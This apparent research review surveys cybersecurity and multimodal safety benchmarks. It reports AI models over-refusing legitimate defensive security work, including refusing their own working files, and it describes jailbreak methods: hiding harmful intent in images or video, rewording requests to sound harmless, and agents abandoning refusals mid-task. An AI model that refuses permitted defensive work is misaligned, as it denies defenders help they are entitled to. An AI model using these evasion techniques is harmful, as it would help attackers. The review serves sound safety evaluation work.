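Meta's CyberSecEval series began in December 2023 and has run longer than any other cybersecurity test suite for language models. In the first version, described in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), a program searched each answer for typical refusal phrases. One model then wrote out what the remaining answers would mean for a cyberattack, and a second decided whether they were malicious. None of these steps ran the code. The second version added requests to misuse a code interpreter, which lets the model run programs it writes. The third included a simulated ransomware attack by an autonomous agent, which tests capability more than refusal.

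| Benchmark | Items | What the model must do | Grading | Code run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 1 (2023) | 1,000 | Help with ten types of attack technique | Phrase search, then two judge models | No |
| RMCBench (2024) | 473 | Write, complete or translate malicious code | Judge model | No |
| RedCode-Gen (2024) | 160 | Write a malicious function from a specification | Judge model, compiler and antivirus scan | Checked with a compiler |
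| RedCode-Exec (2024) | 4,050 | Carry out a risky operation | Scripts that inspect the output and the computer | Yes |
| MalwareBench (2025) | 320 direct requests | Write malicious code | Judge model, four levels | No |
| CIRCLE (2025) | 1,260 | Run code that uses up processor, memory or disk | Record of execution | Yes |
| JAWS-Bench (2025) | 462 | Write or complete malicious code as an agent | Judge model, then execution | Yes |

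In RedCode-Gen, different measures of the same answers gave very different results. GPT-4o refused 19.4% of the specifications, and the judge rated its code accurate in 69.4% of cases. But VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many commercial antivirus products, flagged only 3.8%. Guo and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that the models' code was much less malicious than human-written malware. This is weak evidence, because antivirus products are best at detecting known programs, and new malware that they miss may be more dangerous.

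Claude Opus refused about 99% of the specifications, although it was also good at writing code. A model can therefore be good at code without having a refusal rate as low as GPT-4o's.

RedCode-Exec scores agents with scripts instead of a judge model. Each item runs in a container, an isolated environment that can be discarded afterwards. A script then checks, for example, whether the agent deleted a protected file, and records a refusal, a failed attempt or a success. This works because each operation has a definite effect to look for. There is no such simple check for a request to write a large piece of spyware.

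The later benchmarks don't show a clear trend. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) introduced MalwareBench and tested 29 models on its direct requests. According to Young and Moody's review, the models refused 60.9% of them on average, more than double RMCBench's overall rate. On CIRCLE, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of requests and GPT-4.1 only 0.5%. These requests could mainly harm the machine running the code, so the low rates are less alarming than they look. Young and Moody decline to average the results of the 13 sets they reviewed because the sets differ in requests, tasks and grading. None of the 13 reports a standard statistic for how well raters agreed on which answers were refusals.

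### JAWS-Bench, which runs the programs

*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks each answer in stages, from whether the model agreed to the request to whether the resulting program runs. Its benchmark, JAWS-Bench, puts a coding agent in an empty folder, a folder with one unfinished malicious file, or a project of several files with one function missing. The empty-folder tests reuse 182 written requests from RMCBench.

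A judge model first decides whether the agent complied and whether the result is harmful. Software then checks the harmful programs for syntax errors, and a second agent tries to run them in a container. Let *S* be the set of requests, and let *C*, *H*, *P* and *R* be the cases in which the agent complied, the code was harmful, the code had no syntax errors, and the code ran to the end. The ordinary ASR requires only *C* and *H*, while the strictest rate requires all four:

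$$\text{ASR}_{\text{run}} = \frac{|C \cap H \cap P \cap R|}{|S|}$$

The averages were:

| Starting point | Complied | Harmful | No syntax errors | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder (7 models) | 60.5% | 57.8% | 52.3% | 27.2% |
| One unfinished file (6 models) | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Project of several files (6 models) | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

Fewer than half of the harmful programs ran, and counting only those that ran changed the models' ranking. With an empty folder, Llama 3.1 70B had an attack success rate of 70.2%, compared with 48.9% for Qwen3-235B. But 33.7% of requests to Qwen produced harmful code that ran, compared with 22.7% for Llama.

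The 4.3% for single files is not reassuring, because the agent's errors included failures of skill. In about half of those runs, it failed at least once to insert its code at the marked place, and Saha and colleagues also point to missing imports and incomplete edits. An agent that edits files more reliably could turn many of the same answers into running programs, even if it refused just as often.

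The test checks only that the program finishes without an error, not that it does the damage the user asked for. Some programs may run but do nothing harmful, and others may fail only because the container lacks something they need, such as network access. The strictest rate can therefore be too high or too low, although it is closer to the real danger than a judge's opinion of the text.

The models were generally less safe when working as agents. On the openly malicious requests, the average attack success rate across the seven models rose from about 31% in plain use to 45% in agent use. Saha and colleagues report an average increase of 1.6 times, which is the mean of the seven models' individual ratios. In the logs, agents refused at first, then dropped the refusal as they planned and used their tools. GPT-4.1 was the exception. Its rate fell from 34% to 15%, largely because it stopped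 to ask questions and there was no user to answer them.

Saha and colleagues gave five models a short instruction to check the request and the folder for possible harm before starting. It reduced compliance by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points in four of them and made almost no difference to Qwen3-235B. They did not report how many harmless tasks it would block. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so none of the rates describes the leading systems of late 2026.

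### When models refuse defenders

*CyberSecEval 2* (2024) measured how often models refuse harmless security requests that sound suspicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. The test uses invented requests, so these rates may not match what security staff experience.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 real requests from a competition in which American student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. The rate was far higher for some of the most useful work, at 43.8% for making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malware. The models refused none of the requests about reading system logs.

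These rates are somewhat higher than a strict count would give, because Campbell and colleagues treated vague, generic answers as refusals. Although the paper is recent, the models date from 2024.

The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of the others. Students probably used those words more often in tasks that were closer to an attack, although Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. A better-controlled comparison used requests in which users said they had permission. The models refused 21.8% of these requests, but 13.7% after the researchers removed the claim and left the task the same. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so a model may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. This penalises honest defenders, but a model that accepted every such claim would be easy to deceive.

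*1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing machine-learning research, provides more recent, incidental evidence. It reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook its own working files for suspicious outside code and refused to edit them, but it does not give a rate.

*MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can find weaknesses in software and demonstrate them with a working exploit, and it also counts refusals. Anthropic's safety block interrupted 24 of 96 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 (25.0%) and 42 of 99 with Claude Opus 5 (42.4%). No safety block interrupted the 86 runs with GPT-5.5, the 91 with GPT-5.6 Sol or the 99 with GLM-5.2. The two Claude models ran in Anthropic's own agent software and the others in a different program, so the comparison is between whole products, not just models. A block did not always end the attempt, and agents still demonstrated a weakness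 in 11 of the 66 interrupted runs.

It is debatable whether those blocks were mistakes. The researchers had a legitimate purpose, but the same exploit would be useful to an attacker, and the provider could not tell from the request which of them had sent it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes weighing how much the answer would contribute to an attack, and how harmful that attack could be, against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. The technical difficulty of the task affects both sides of the comparison. This gives developers a consistent rule, but a researcher and an attacker who send the same request still get the same answer.

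### Tiered access

Under tiered access, the developer verifies users' identity and work separately from the conversation and gives approved defenders help that the public model refuses.

The main advantage is that the model no longer has to judge a claim it cannot check. A hospital's security team can prove its identity once and then ask direct questions about malware. The arrangement works less well for students, volunteers and small firms, who may need help during an attack without time to apply for access. An approved user may also misuse the access or lose control of an account. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can avoid the restrictions by choosing a model without safeguards.

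Tiered access also means that a single refusal rate no longer describes a model. A tester with an ordinary account might find that the model refuses nearly all exploit requests, while an approved defender might find that it answers most of them. *MobileCybench* notes that its results for the Claude models hold only for the agent software and level of authorisation it used. Its scores reflect both the models' skill and the effect of the blocks, and it does not estimate how the models would have scored without the blocks.

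### Malicious programs requested through images

Software that turns pictures into code is already common. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) describes systems that write Python programs from flowcharts. It also describes Code-Vision, a benchmark in which a flowchart specifies an algorithm and the resulting code must pass strict tests. A user could therefore ask for a malicious program by supplying a diagram of it or a screenshot of its unfinished code.

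We found no published refusal rate for malicious programs requested using images, though one may exist. Young and Moody's review excludes image-based tests by design, so their absence from it is not evidence that there are none. The closest match is *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle several kinds of input and output. Its instructions for creating test items include a type in which a screenshot contains the malicious code and the written request is harmless by itself. The instructions do not show how often models refuse such items.

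RMCBench's completion items would be a good starting point for a test because the tester could show the model the same unfinished code once as text and once as a screenshot. The tester would also need to check that the model read the screenshot correctly. A single misread character can stop a program from running, so a low rate of working programs could reflect poor reading instead of better refusals.

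## Testing image requests about weapons and hacking

An image can be essential to a harmful request or add nothing to it. If a user uploads a photograph of a firearm and asks how to build a firearm, the text alone reveals the danger. But if the user asks only how to build "this", the model has to look at the photograph to know what the user wants. A test that mixes the two kinds of request can't show whether a model recognises danger in images.

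### What the image contributes

In the simplest items, the image illustrates a danger that the text already states. For example, an item may pair a drawing of an explosive device with a written request to build one. The item looks multimodal, but a model could judge the request correctly from the text alone.

The image can also show an object that the text doesn't name. For example, a user might ask where to get the item shown, which is an illegal weapon. The model must recognise the item before it can judge the request.

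Some images show the request as written text, for example in a screenshot or on a printed page. The model's refusals then have to work on words that reach it through the visual encoder. The older benchmark FigStep uses this format.

In the hardest items, the image and the question are each harmless on their own. For example, a user might share a photograph of a laptop at its login screen and ask for help with a forgotten password. If the photograph also shows that the laptop belongs to someone else, the image and question together may be a request for unauthorised access. The user could equally be helping a relative, so it is less clear that the model should refuse.

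### Four combinations of image and text

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *USB*, classify each item by whether the image is risky on its own and whether the text is. The Unified Safety Benchmark (USB) crosses the four resulting combinations with 61 risk categories, which gives 244 cells. These examples show what the combinations look like for weapons and hacking:

| Image | Text | Example |
|---|---|---|
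| Risky | Risky | A diagram of an explosive device and a request for help building it |
| Risky | Safe | A photograph of an illegal weapon and a question about where to get the item shown |
| Safe | Risky | A photograph of an ordinary office and a request for malicious code |
| Safe | Safe | A photograph of someone else's laptop and a question about a forgotten password |

Zheng and colleagues first pooled 13 existing benchmarks and found at least 20 items for only 146 of the 244 cells. To fill the gaps, they used language models to write risk scenarios and questions, and image generators to draw the pictures. Human annotators then checked the results. The main set has 13,175 pairs, more than 60% of them synthetic, and a harder set has 3,785.

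USB also kept only items that drew a harmful answer from at least one of 12 open-source models. Its scores therefore describe requests that had already worked on some model, and a typical harmful request would probably succeed less often. Selecting items this way may also make those 12 models look worse compared with commercial ones.

The main measure is the safety rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a safe response, as judged by GPT-4o. The rates below cover USB's Public Safety domain, which includes hacking, hazardous materials and violent crime, as well as milder matters such as trademark infringement. The last row averages all 22 models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

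| Model | Both risky | Only text risky | Only image risky | Neither risky alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.2% | 93.9% | 88.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 94.6% | 94.2% | 83.9% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.9% | 89.6% | 66.6% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.7% | 85.5% | 54.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 87.2% | 47.5% | 26.1% |
| VILA-13B | 9.2% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 12.3% |
| Average of 22 models | 64.8% | 63.9% | 38.1% | 29.1% |

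When the text was risky, the average safety rate was almost the same whether or not the image was risky too. When the text was safe, the rate fell by more than 25 points. The four columns contain different requests, which may explain some of the fall, but the pattern suggests that most models decide whether to refuse mainly from the text.

The size of the effect varies by model. GPT-4o's safety rate fell by 61 points between the first column and the last, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15. VILA-13B shows no such pattern, as its safety rate was very low in all four columns. Newer models did better within most families, so the large gaps in older models are a poor guide to current ones. A high safety rate may partly reflect general caution, as Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 18.3% of the harmless requests in a companion test, compared with 0.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. But VILA-13B refused 18.6% of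 them despite its very low safety rate, so a model that often refuses harmless requests is not necessarily safe.

### How the text shortcut works

An image test item has a text shortcut when its written question reveals the danger without the image. For example, when a picture of a weapon is paired with a question that names the weapon, the model refuses because it learned to refuse that type of request in text. The tester then records a safe response to a dangerous image, although the model would have given the same response to a blank image.

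Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage and define it with a judge *J* that labels an input safe or unsafe. For an item with text *T* and image *I*, there is leakage if

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

In other words, the judge considers the item dangerous and reaches the same verdict from the text alone.

A little arithmetic shows how much leakage can raise a score. Let *l* be the share of items that leak, *s* the model's safety rate on those items, and *v* its safety rate on items where the danger is visible only in the image. Its overall safety rate is

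$$S = l\,s + (1-l)\,v$$

Suppose that 99% of the items leak, and that the model responds safely to 97% of those but only 14% of the rest. Its score is 96.2%. If the developer then trained the model to respond safely to every item that doesn't leak, the score would rise only to 97.0%. On a benchmark with no leaking items, the same improvement would raise the score from 14% to 100%.

### The evidence that benchmarks leak

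Hu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier, on the items of four image benchmarks, with and without their images. In SafeBench, the question set behind FigStep, the classifier labelled 54.8% of items unsafe with the image and 54.4% unsafe both with and without it. The difference was under one percentage point in all four benchmarks, so the text alone was enough for the classifier to flag almost every item it flagged with the image.

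This evidence is weaker than it looks because the classifier is bad at detecting danger in images. Zheng and colleagues tested its successor, Llama Guard 4, on responses that people had labelled. It caught 43.1% of the harmful cases when the text was explicitly risky, 11.2% when the risk came only from the image, and 7.3% when the image and text were each harmless on its own. They report similarly poor results for Llama Guard 3 Vision. A classifier that largely ignores images will give the same verdict with and without them, even on items that don't leak. Hu and colleagues also ran the check with GPT-4o, but their training experiment is more convincing because it does not depend on the classifier detecting danger in images.

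In that experiment, they used only text examples to train some models to refuse, and pairs of images and text to train others. If the benchmarks required models to understand images, the models trained only on text should have done noticeably worse. The table gives safety rates before and after ordinary training on examples of good answers. It covers SafeBench, another older benchmark called VLSafe, and VLSBench, which Hu and colleagues designed to avoid leakage.

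| Model and training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, no extra training | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, text only | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, images and text | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, no extra training | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, images and text | 100% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

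Safety training on text alone was enough to bring both models above 96% on the older image benchmarks, but LLaVA trained this way responded safely to only 14% of VLSBench. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Hu and colleagues used a different judge for VLSBench than for the older benchmarks.

Text-only training raised Qwen2-VL's VLSBench score by 54 points, and adding images to the training raised it by only another 11. Refusals learned from text evidently carried over to images much better in this model than in LLaVA, a weak model from 2023. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* also reports uneven transfer. The conclusion that text-only safety training fails on images therefore holds for LLaVA but only partly for Qwen2-VL.

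Leaking items are still useful because real users often do write out what they want, and attaching even an irrelevant picture can weaken a refusal that works in plain text. An item that pairs a dangerous question with a harmless photograph tests for this problem well. A high score shows that the model still refuses dangerous text requests when an image is attached, but it does not show that the model recognises a weapon.

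### Removing the danger from the text

VLSBench has 2,241 pairs of questions and images, including 244 on weapon-related violence and 226 on cybercrime. Hu and colleagues began with harmful questions and had GPT-4o rewrite each one until the words no longer revealed what the image showed. The images came from existing collections or an image generator, and another model checked that each generated image matched its description. GPT-4o then removed pairs that were not dangerous or whose question and image didn't match, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand.

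The 2024 models did badly on VLSBench. GPT-4o responded safely to 21.4% of the items, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 26.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.8%. But failures are often milder than giving weapon instructions, so a low score doesn't establish a high rate of dangerous help. The grading rules count an answer as unsafe if it responds directly without acknowledging the safety concern, and as safe if it helps but adds a suitable warning. Nearly all of Gemini's safe responses were warnings, and it refused only 1.3% of the requests.

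The scores also differ between research teams. Zheng and colleagues report that ten models averaged 56.0% on VLSBench. Five of those models average 22.2% in Hu and colleagues' own results. The other five would have to average about 90% to bring the overall average to 56.0%, which is implausible because they include VILA-13B, which responded safely to only 11.7% of USB. The two teams must have run or graded the test differently, although both name GPT-4o as the judge. Both teams found VLSBench hard relative to other image benchmarks, and that ranking is more dependable than either set of scores.

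A tester can check any image benchmark for leakage by sending the questions without their images. If the refusal rate barely changes, the images probably aren't contributing much. The tester also needs to read the refusals, since a model may decline a question only because the picture it refers to is missing.

### USB's results on weapons and hacking

USB's Military group covers weapon-making and the disclosure of military secrets and personnel information. Network Attacks covers hacking, phishing, password cracking and malicious code. Hazardous and Controlled Materials includes pathogens, dangerous chemicals, drug precursors and bladed weapons. The safety rates below combine results from all four types of image-text pair.

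| Model | Military | Network attacks | Hazardous materials | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 82.4% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.3% | 74.2% | 84.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.2% | 66.1% | 72.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 64.2% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

The two safest models did worse on all three of these groups than overall, whereas every commercial model in Video-SafetyBench did better on weapons than overall. The difference may come from the requests, because many of USB's items hide the danger in the image and only 221 of the 690 Military items are about making weapons. On the harder set, Claude Sonnet 4's safety rate fell to 65.8% on network attacks, and Qwen3.6-Plus's fell to 59.5% on the Military group.

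Zheng and colleagues finished most of their tests by March 2025 and added several newer models in April 2026. The rates for Qwen3.6-Plus are therefore more current than those for GPT-4o, which are mainly of historical interest.

### Newer tests built on MM-SafetyBench

MM-SafetyBench (2023) was an early large-scale test of image requests. It has about 5,000 items in 13 categories and pairs generated images with questions that are either explicit or reworded to sound harmless. The images did not always convey the intended danger. When Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reused the benchmark for *MME-Safety*, they kept only 430 pairs in which the image and text together conveyed it clearly.

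Models now handle this format fairly well, with exceptions. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine recent models and found an average attack success rate (ASR) of 21.8%. Rates ranged from 4.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 45.4% for MiniCPM-V 4.5, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 9.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 10.8%.

The same nine models did far worse on SceneSafetyBench, which Wu and colleagues introduce, with an average ASR of 64.3%. The benchmark has 400 pairs in eight of MM-SafetyBench's categories. Most of its images show a whole situation, including objects and how they relate, and each question depends on what the image shows.

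| Model | Malware (110 items) | Physical harm (78) | Illegal activity (87) | All (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 25.5% | 5.1% | 10.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 20.5% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.5% | 48.7% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.7% | 78.2% | 88.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.4% | 78.2% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
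| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 89.7% | 97.7% | 92.3% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 99.1% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 93.8% |
| Average | 82.8% | 59.4% | 60.2% | 64.3% |

Malware accounts for many of the failures, especially among the commercial models, including 90 of the 138 items on which GPT-5.6 Luna failed. Without the malware items, Luna's ASR would be 16.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5's would be 14.1%.

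These rates are not directly comparable with those from tests that use one attempt per question. Wu and colleagues tried every item three times and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. Under this rule, a model with a 20% chance of giving harmful help on each independent attempt would fail 49% of the items. The rule accounts for users who keep trying, but it makes occasional failures look common.

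A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the answers for harmfulness, for how well they served the original request, and for detail. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three people on 94% of 50 sampled answers. All 50 came from InternVL3.5-8B, so the check is weak evidence of how well the judge graded more cautious models. Unlike JAWS-Bench, the test does not run any code, so some of the malware it counts may not work.

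The choice of models is another limitation. Six of the nine are small enough to run on a single good computer, and none of the three commercial models is its developer's flagship. The results show that scene images can cause failures in several current products, but the most capable models could fail at a very different rate.

### Does the scene matter, or just the picture?

Wu and colleagues used 50 of their items to find out what in the image causes the failures. They sent two models the original harmful question as text, a reworded question as text, and the reworded question with each of three images. The first image showed one relevant object, the second several unconnected objects, and the third the complete scene.

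Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful help on 4% of the original questions and none of the reworded ones. The rate rose to 40% with an image of one object, 66% with several objects and 76% with the scene. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, an older model, gave harmful help on 50% of the original questions and 44% of the reworded ones. Its rate rose to between 86% and 88% with any of the images.

These results are strong evidence that a relevant image can make these two models less safe, but weaker evidence for the paper's more specific claim that the effect depends on a coherent scene. The difference between several objects and a scene was not statistically significant for Qwen3-VL, and scenes did not affect LLaVA more than single objects did. Adding more relevant detail might explain most of the increase.

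The reworded text is also an awkward baseline because Wu and colleagues wrote those questions to go with an image. Without one, the model may lack the information it needs to answer. Their labels allow only refusal or compliance, so a confused or useless reply may count as a refusal. The original text is the fairer comparison because it makes sense alone. Against that baseline, the ASR still rose by 72 points for Qwen3-VL and 36 for LLaVA.

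### Indirect requests and severe harm

*MME-Safety* varies how openly the image and the text each reveal the danger. The most open images show something harmful and include words that state the user's aim. Images at the middle level show the harmful object without those words, and the least open images are neutral. The text also has three levels: an explicit request, an indirect description, and a question that is harmless on its own. The benchmark has 3,801 image-text pairs spread almost evenly over the nine combinations.

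Shi and colleagues tested 17 models and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Qwen3-VL 235B had the lowest rate of harmful answers at 11.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning at 11.9%. The rate was 15.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 34.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55.6% for DeepSeek-VL2. The worst model's rate was about five times the best model's, so an average over all 17 depends mostly on which models the researchers chose.

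Models refused less often as the text became less direct, particularly when the image did not state the aim either. But hiding the danger in both the text and the image also made the requests harder to understand. With harmless-sounding text, the share of relevant answers fell from 93% with the most explicit images to 50.8% with neutral ones. Some models may look safe on the hardest items only because they misunderstand the request, which is why some researchers report the conditional attack success rate (C-ASR).

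GPT-4o also scored how much harm each request could cause if someone carried it out. Models gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests with minor consequences, 23.2% of those with serious but non-lethal consequences, and 23.7% of those that could be lethal or catastrophic. The rate was somewhat lower above the lowest level of harm, but no lower for potential deaths than for lasting injury. The highest group includes both threats to one person and mass-casualty weapons, so its rate doesn't apply to weapons alone.

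Economic harm had the highest rate of harmful answers of the nine risk categories, at 36.8%, above malware, physical harm and illegal activity. In SceneSafetyBench, by contrast, malware was by far the worst category and economic harm was below the average. The two papers use the same category names, but their models, questions and rules for counting a success all differ, so a ranking of risks from either one may not hold for other requests.

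For some hacking items, it is also debatable whether an answer is harmful. One request in *MME-Safety* describes a well-known technique for exploiting software flaws. Qwen3-VL 235B explained the technique with an example and a warning to use it only for study or authorised research. GPT-4o marked the answer as harmful, though a computer security course might teach the same material. Young and Moody recommend separating requests for security knowledge from requests for malicious programs, but none of these image benchmarks does so consistently.

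### Does better reasoning make image answers safer?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. This could help with image requests because the model can work out what the picture and question mean together. It could also do harm if the model starts working through the task and stops considering whether it should help.

Shi and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought makes models less safe. Their evidence comes from three models tested with and without it.

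| Model | Harmful answers without reasoning | With reasoning | Refusals without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 14.7% | 43.7% | 71.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 11.3% | 15.3% | 78.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.8% | 14.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |

All three models gave harmful answers more often with reasoning, but Llama accounts for about 85% of the combined increase. Claude's increase of 1.2 points could be due to chance, even with 3,801 items, and its harmful answers were slightly less severe with reasoning than without. The two Qwen3-VL versions, one of which reasons, were trained separately, so other differences in their training could explain the gap between them. The results support a warning about particular models more than a general rule that reasoning reduces safety.

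Other results are also mixed. Hu and colleagues found that LLaVA-CoT, a version of Llama 3.2 Vision retrained to reason, responded safely to 12.3% of VLSBench, compared with 26.3% for the original. But they also found that QVQ-72B, another reasoning model, did somewhat better than the Qwen model they compared it with. On SceneSafetyBench, Phi-4-reasoning-vision had the lowest ASR and GLM-4.1V-Thinking had the highest, and both are reasoning models. How developers train a model to reason probably matters more than whether it reasons, as the earlier chemistry results also suggested.

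Testers can grade a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In Qwen3-VL 235B, 19.6% of the reasoning traces contained harmful content, compared with 15.3% of the final answers. The model sometimes worked through harmful material and then left it out of its reply, which offers little protection if the user can read the trace. Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite pattern, with harmful content in 17.2% of traces and 34.4% of answers. A monitor that checked only the model's reasoning would have missed many of the harmful replies.

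Reasoning matters even more when a request depends on several images, because the model has to work out how they relate. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) introduces MIR-SafetyBench, which tests for these risks. A weak model may have a low ASR because it can't connect the images and so can't give the dangerous answer. If its successor connects them correctly and refuses at the same rate, the ASR may rise even though the safety training is no worse. To distinguish poor reasoning from refusal, a tester could first ask each model a harmless question that requires it to connect the same images.

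## Testing video requests about crime and dangerous acts

Unlike a photograph of a broken lock, a video can show the whole process of breaking it, with the steps in an order that a viewer could copy. A user can also avoid naming the crime by asking a model how to do what the person in the video is doing.

The user in this situation already has the footage, but the model could add to the danger by turning it into written instructions, filling in details it doesn't show, or adapting the process to the user's circumstances.

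### How frame sampling can miss the decisive moment

Many video models look at only 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames, according to Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*. If the number of frames is fixed, the gaps between them grow with the length of the video. Suppose that a video lasts *L* seconds, the model receives *N* frames, and the important event lasts *d* seconds and could start at any time. The chance that at least one frame shows the event is roughly

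$$P(\text{seen}) = \min\left(1, \frac{dN}{L}\right)$$

If frames are sampled at even intervals, the chance that at least one shows a half-second event in a ten-second clip is 80% with 16 frames and 40% with 8. With 16 frames from a two-minute video, the chance of capturing a three-second event is only 40%.

A model can look safer than it is if the sampled frames leave out the event, so testers should note when the event happens and check that the frames include it.

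### How Liu and colleagues made their videos

Video-SafetyBench, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2025, pairs each of 1,132 generated ten-second videos with two questions. One states the harmful aim explicitly, while the other sounds harmless because it replaces the incriminating words with a reference to the video, such as "the device shown". Since both questions use the same video, the difference between their results measures the effect of moving the harmful content from the text to the video.

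Language models wrote about 80% of the explicit questions, and the rest came from existing safety datasets, some with rewording. GPT-4o then expanded each question into a description of a scene, which an image generator turned into a picture. GPT-4o also described a plausible movement based on the picture, and a video generator used that description to animate it. People checked the harmless-sounding question, the picture, the movement and the final video, and any part that didn't convey the harmful aim was revised until it did.

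The researchers tested 24 models, the newest of them from March 2025.

### Explicit and harmless-sounding questions

The average attack success rate (ASR) was 39.1% for explicit questions and 67.2% for harmless-sounding ones. The difference is 28.1 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 72%, not 28.1% as Liu and colleagues describe it.

All 24 models did worse on the harmless-sounding questions than on the explicit ones. The ASR rose by about 53 points for Qwen-VL-Max, from 25.4% to 78.3%, but by only 12 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 7.8% to 19.9%. It rose by 7 points for LLaVA-Video-7B, which had already given harmful help on 77.7% of the explicit questions.

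The table shows the categories closest to crime, weapons and physical harm. Each cell gives the rate for explicit questions, then the rate for harmless-sounding questions.

| Category | Average of 24 models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 17.4% / 46.7% | 1.0% / 11.5% | 0.0% / 1.0% |
| Non-violent crimes | 24.0% / 69.4% | 3.1% / 33.3% | 1.0% / 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 41.7% / 71.5% | 8.0% / 33.0% | 3.0% / 19.0% |
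| Suicide and self-harm | 27.2% / 55.2% | 8.3% / 26.0% | 2.1% / 9.4% |
| All 13 categories | 39.1% / 67.2% | 14.8% / 43.3% | 7.9% / 23.8% |

Violent crime had the lowest rates of the four categories, perhaps because an assault is easy to recognise and rarely has an innocent explanation. The non-violent crimes include theft, fraud, hacking, drug offences and illegal firearms. These can look like ordinary activity on video because, for example, a viewer can't tell whose computer someone is typing on.

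The weapons results are more worrying. The seven commercial models' average ASR rose from 8.4% on explicit weapons questions to 39.4% on harmless-sounding versions. For the 17 open-source models, it rose from 55.4% to 84.6%. The commercial models' low ASR on the explicit questions therefore depended heavily on the wording. As in the image tests, the models seem to have recognised danger much more reliably in text than in video.

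Model size alone was a poor predictor of safety. On the harmless-sounding questions, the ASR was 68.7% for the Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters, 73.2% for the 32-billion model and 74.0% for the 72-billion model. Each rate has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the difference between the two larger models may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models follow complex instructions better and are therefore more likely to comply. But the larger LLaVA-Video model had a lower ASR than the smaller one (79.9% compared with 84.5%), and two sizes of InternVL2.5 had almost the same ASR.

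### Is a video more dangerous than a still image?

Liu and colleagues also report that the average ASR was 8.6% higher for video inputs than for still images. They don't say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. It is probably the latter, because they also write the 28.1-point difference with a percent sign.

Four large open-source models received between 1 and 64 frames of the same videos. On harmless-sounding questions, the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 66.9% with one frame to 77.2% with 64. On explicit questions, the ASR of LLaVA-Video-72B rose from 52.0% to 72.0%. This is a better comparison than one between separate image and video benchmarks because the questions stay the same.

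However, it doesn't establish that movement is the cause. Sixty-four frames contain more visual information than one and make the input much longer. The video's content doesn't easily explain LLaVA-Video's increase, because the explicit question already states the danger. The extra frames may have weakened its refusals, as an irrelevant picture can. To isolate the effect of movement, a tester could compare the video with the same frames in random order and with one frame repeated 64 times.

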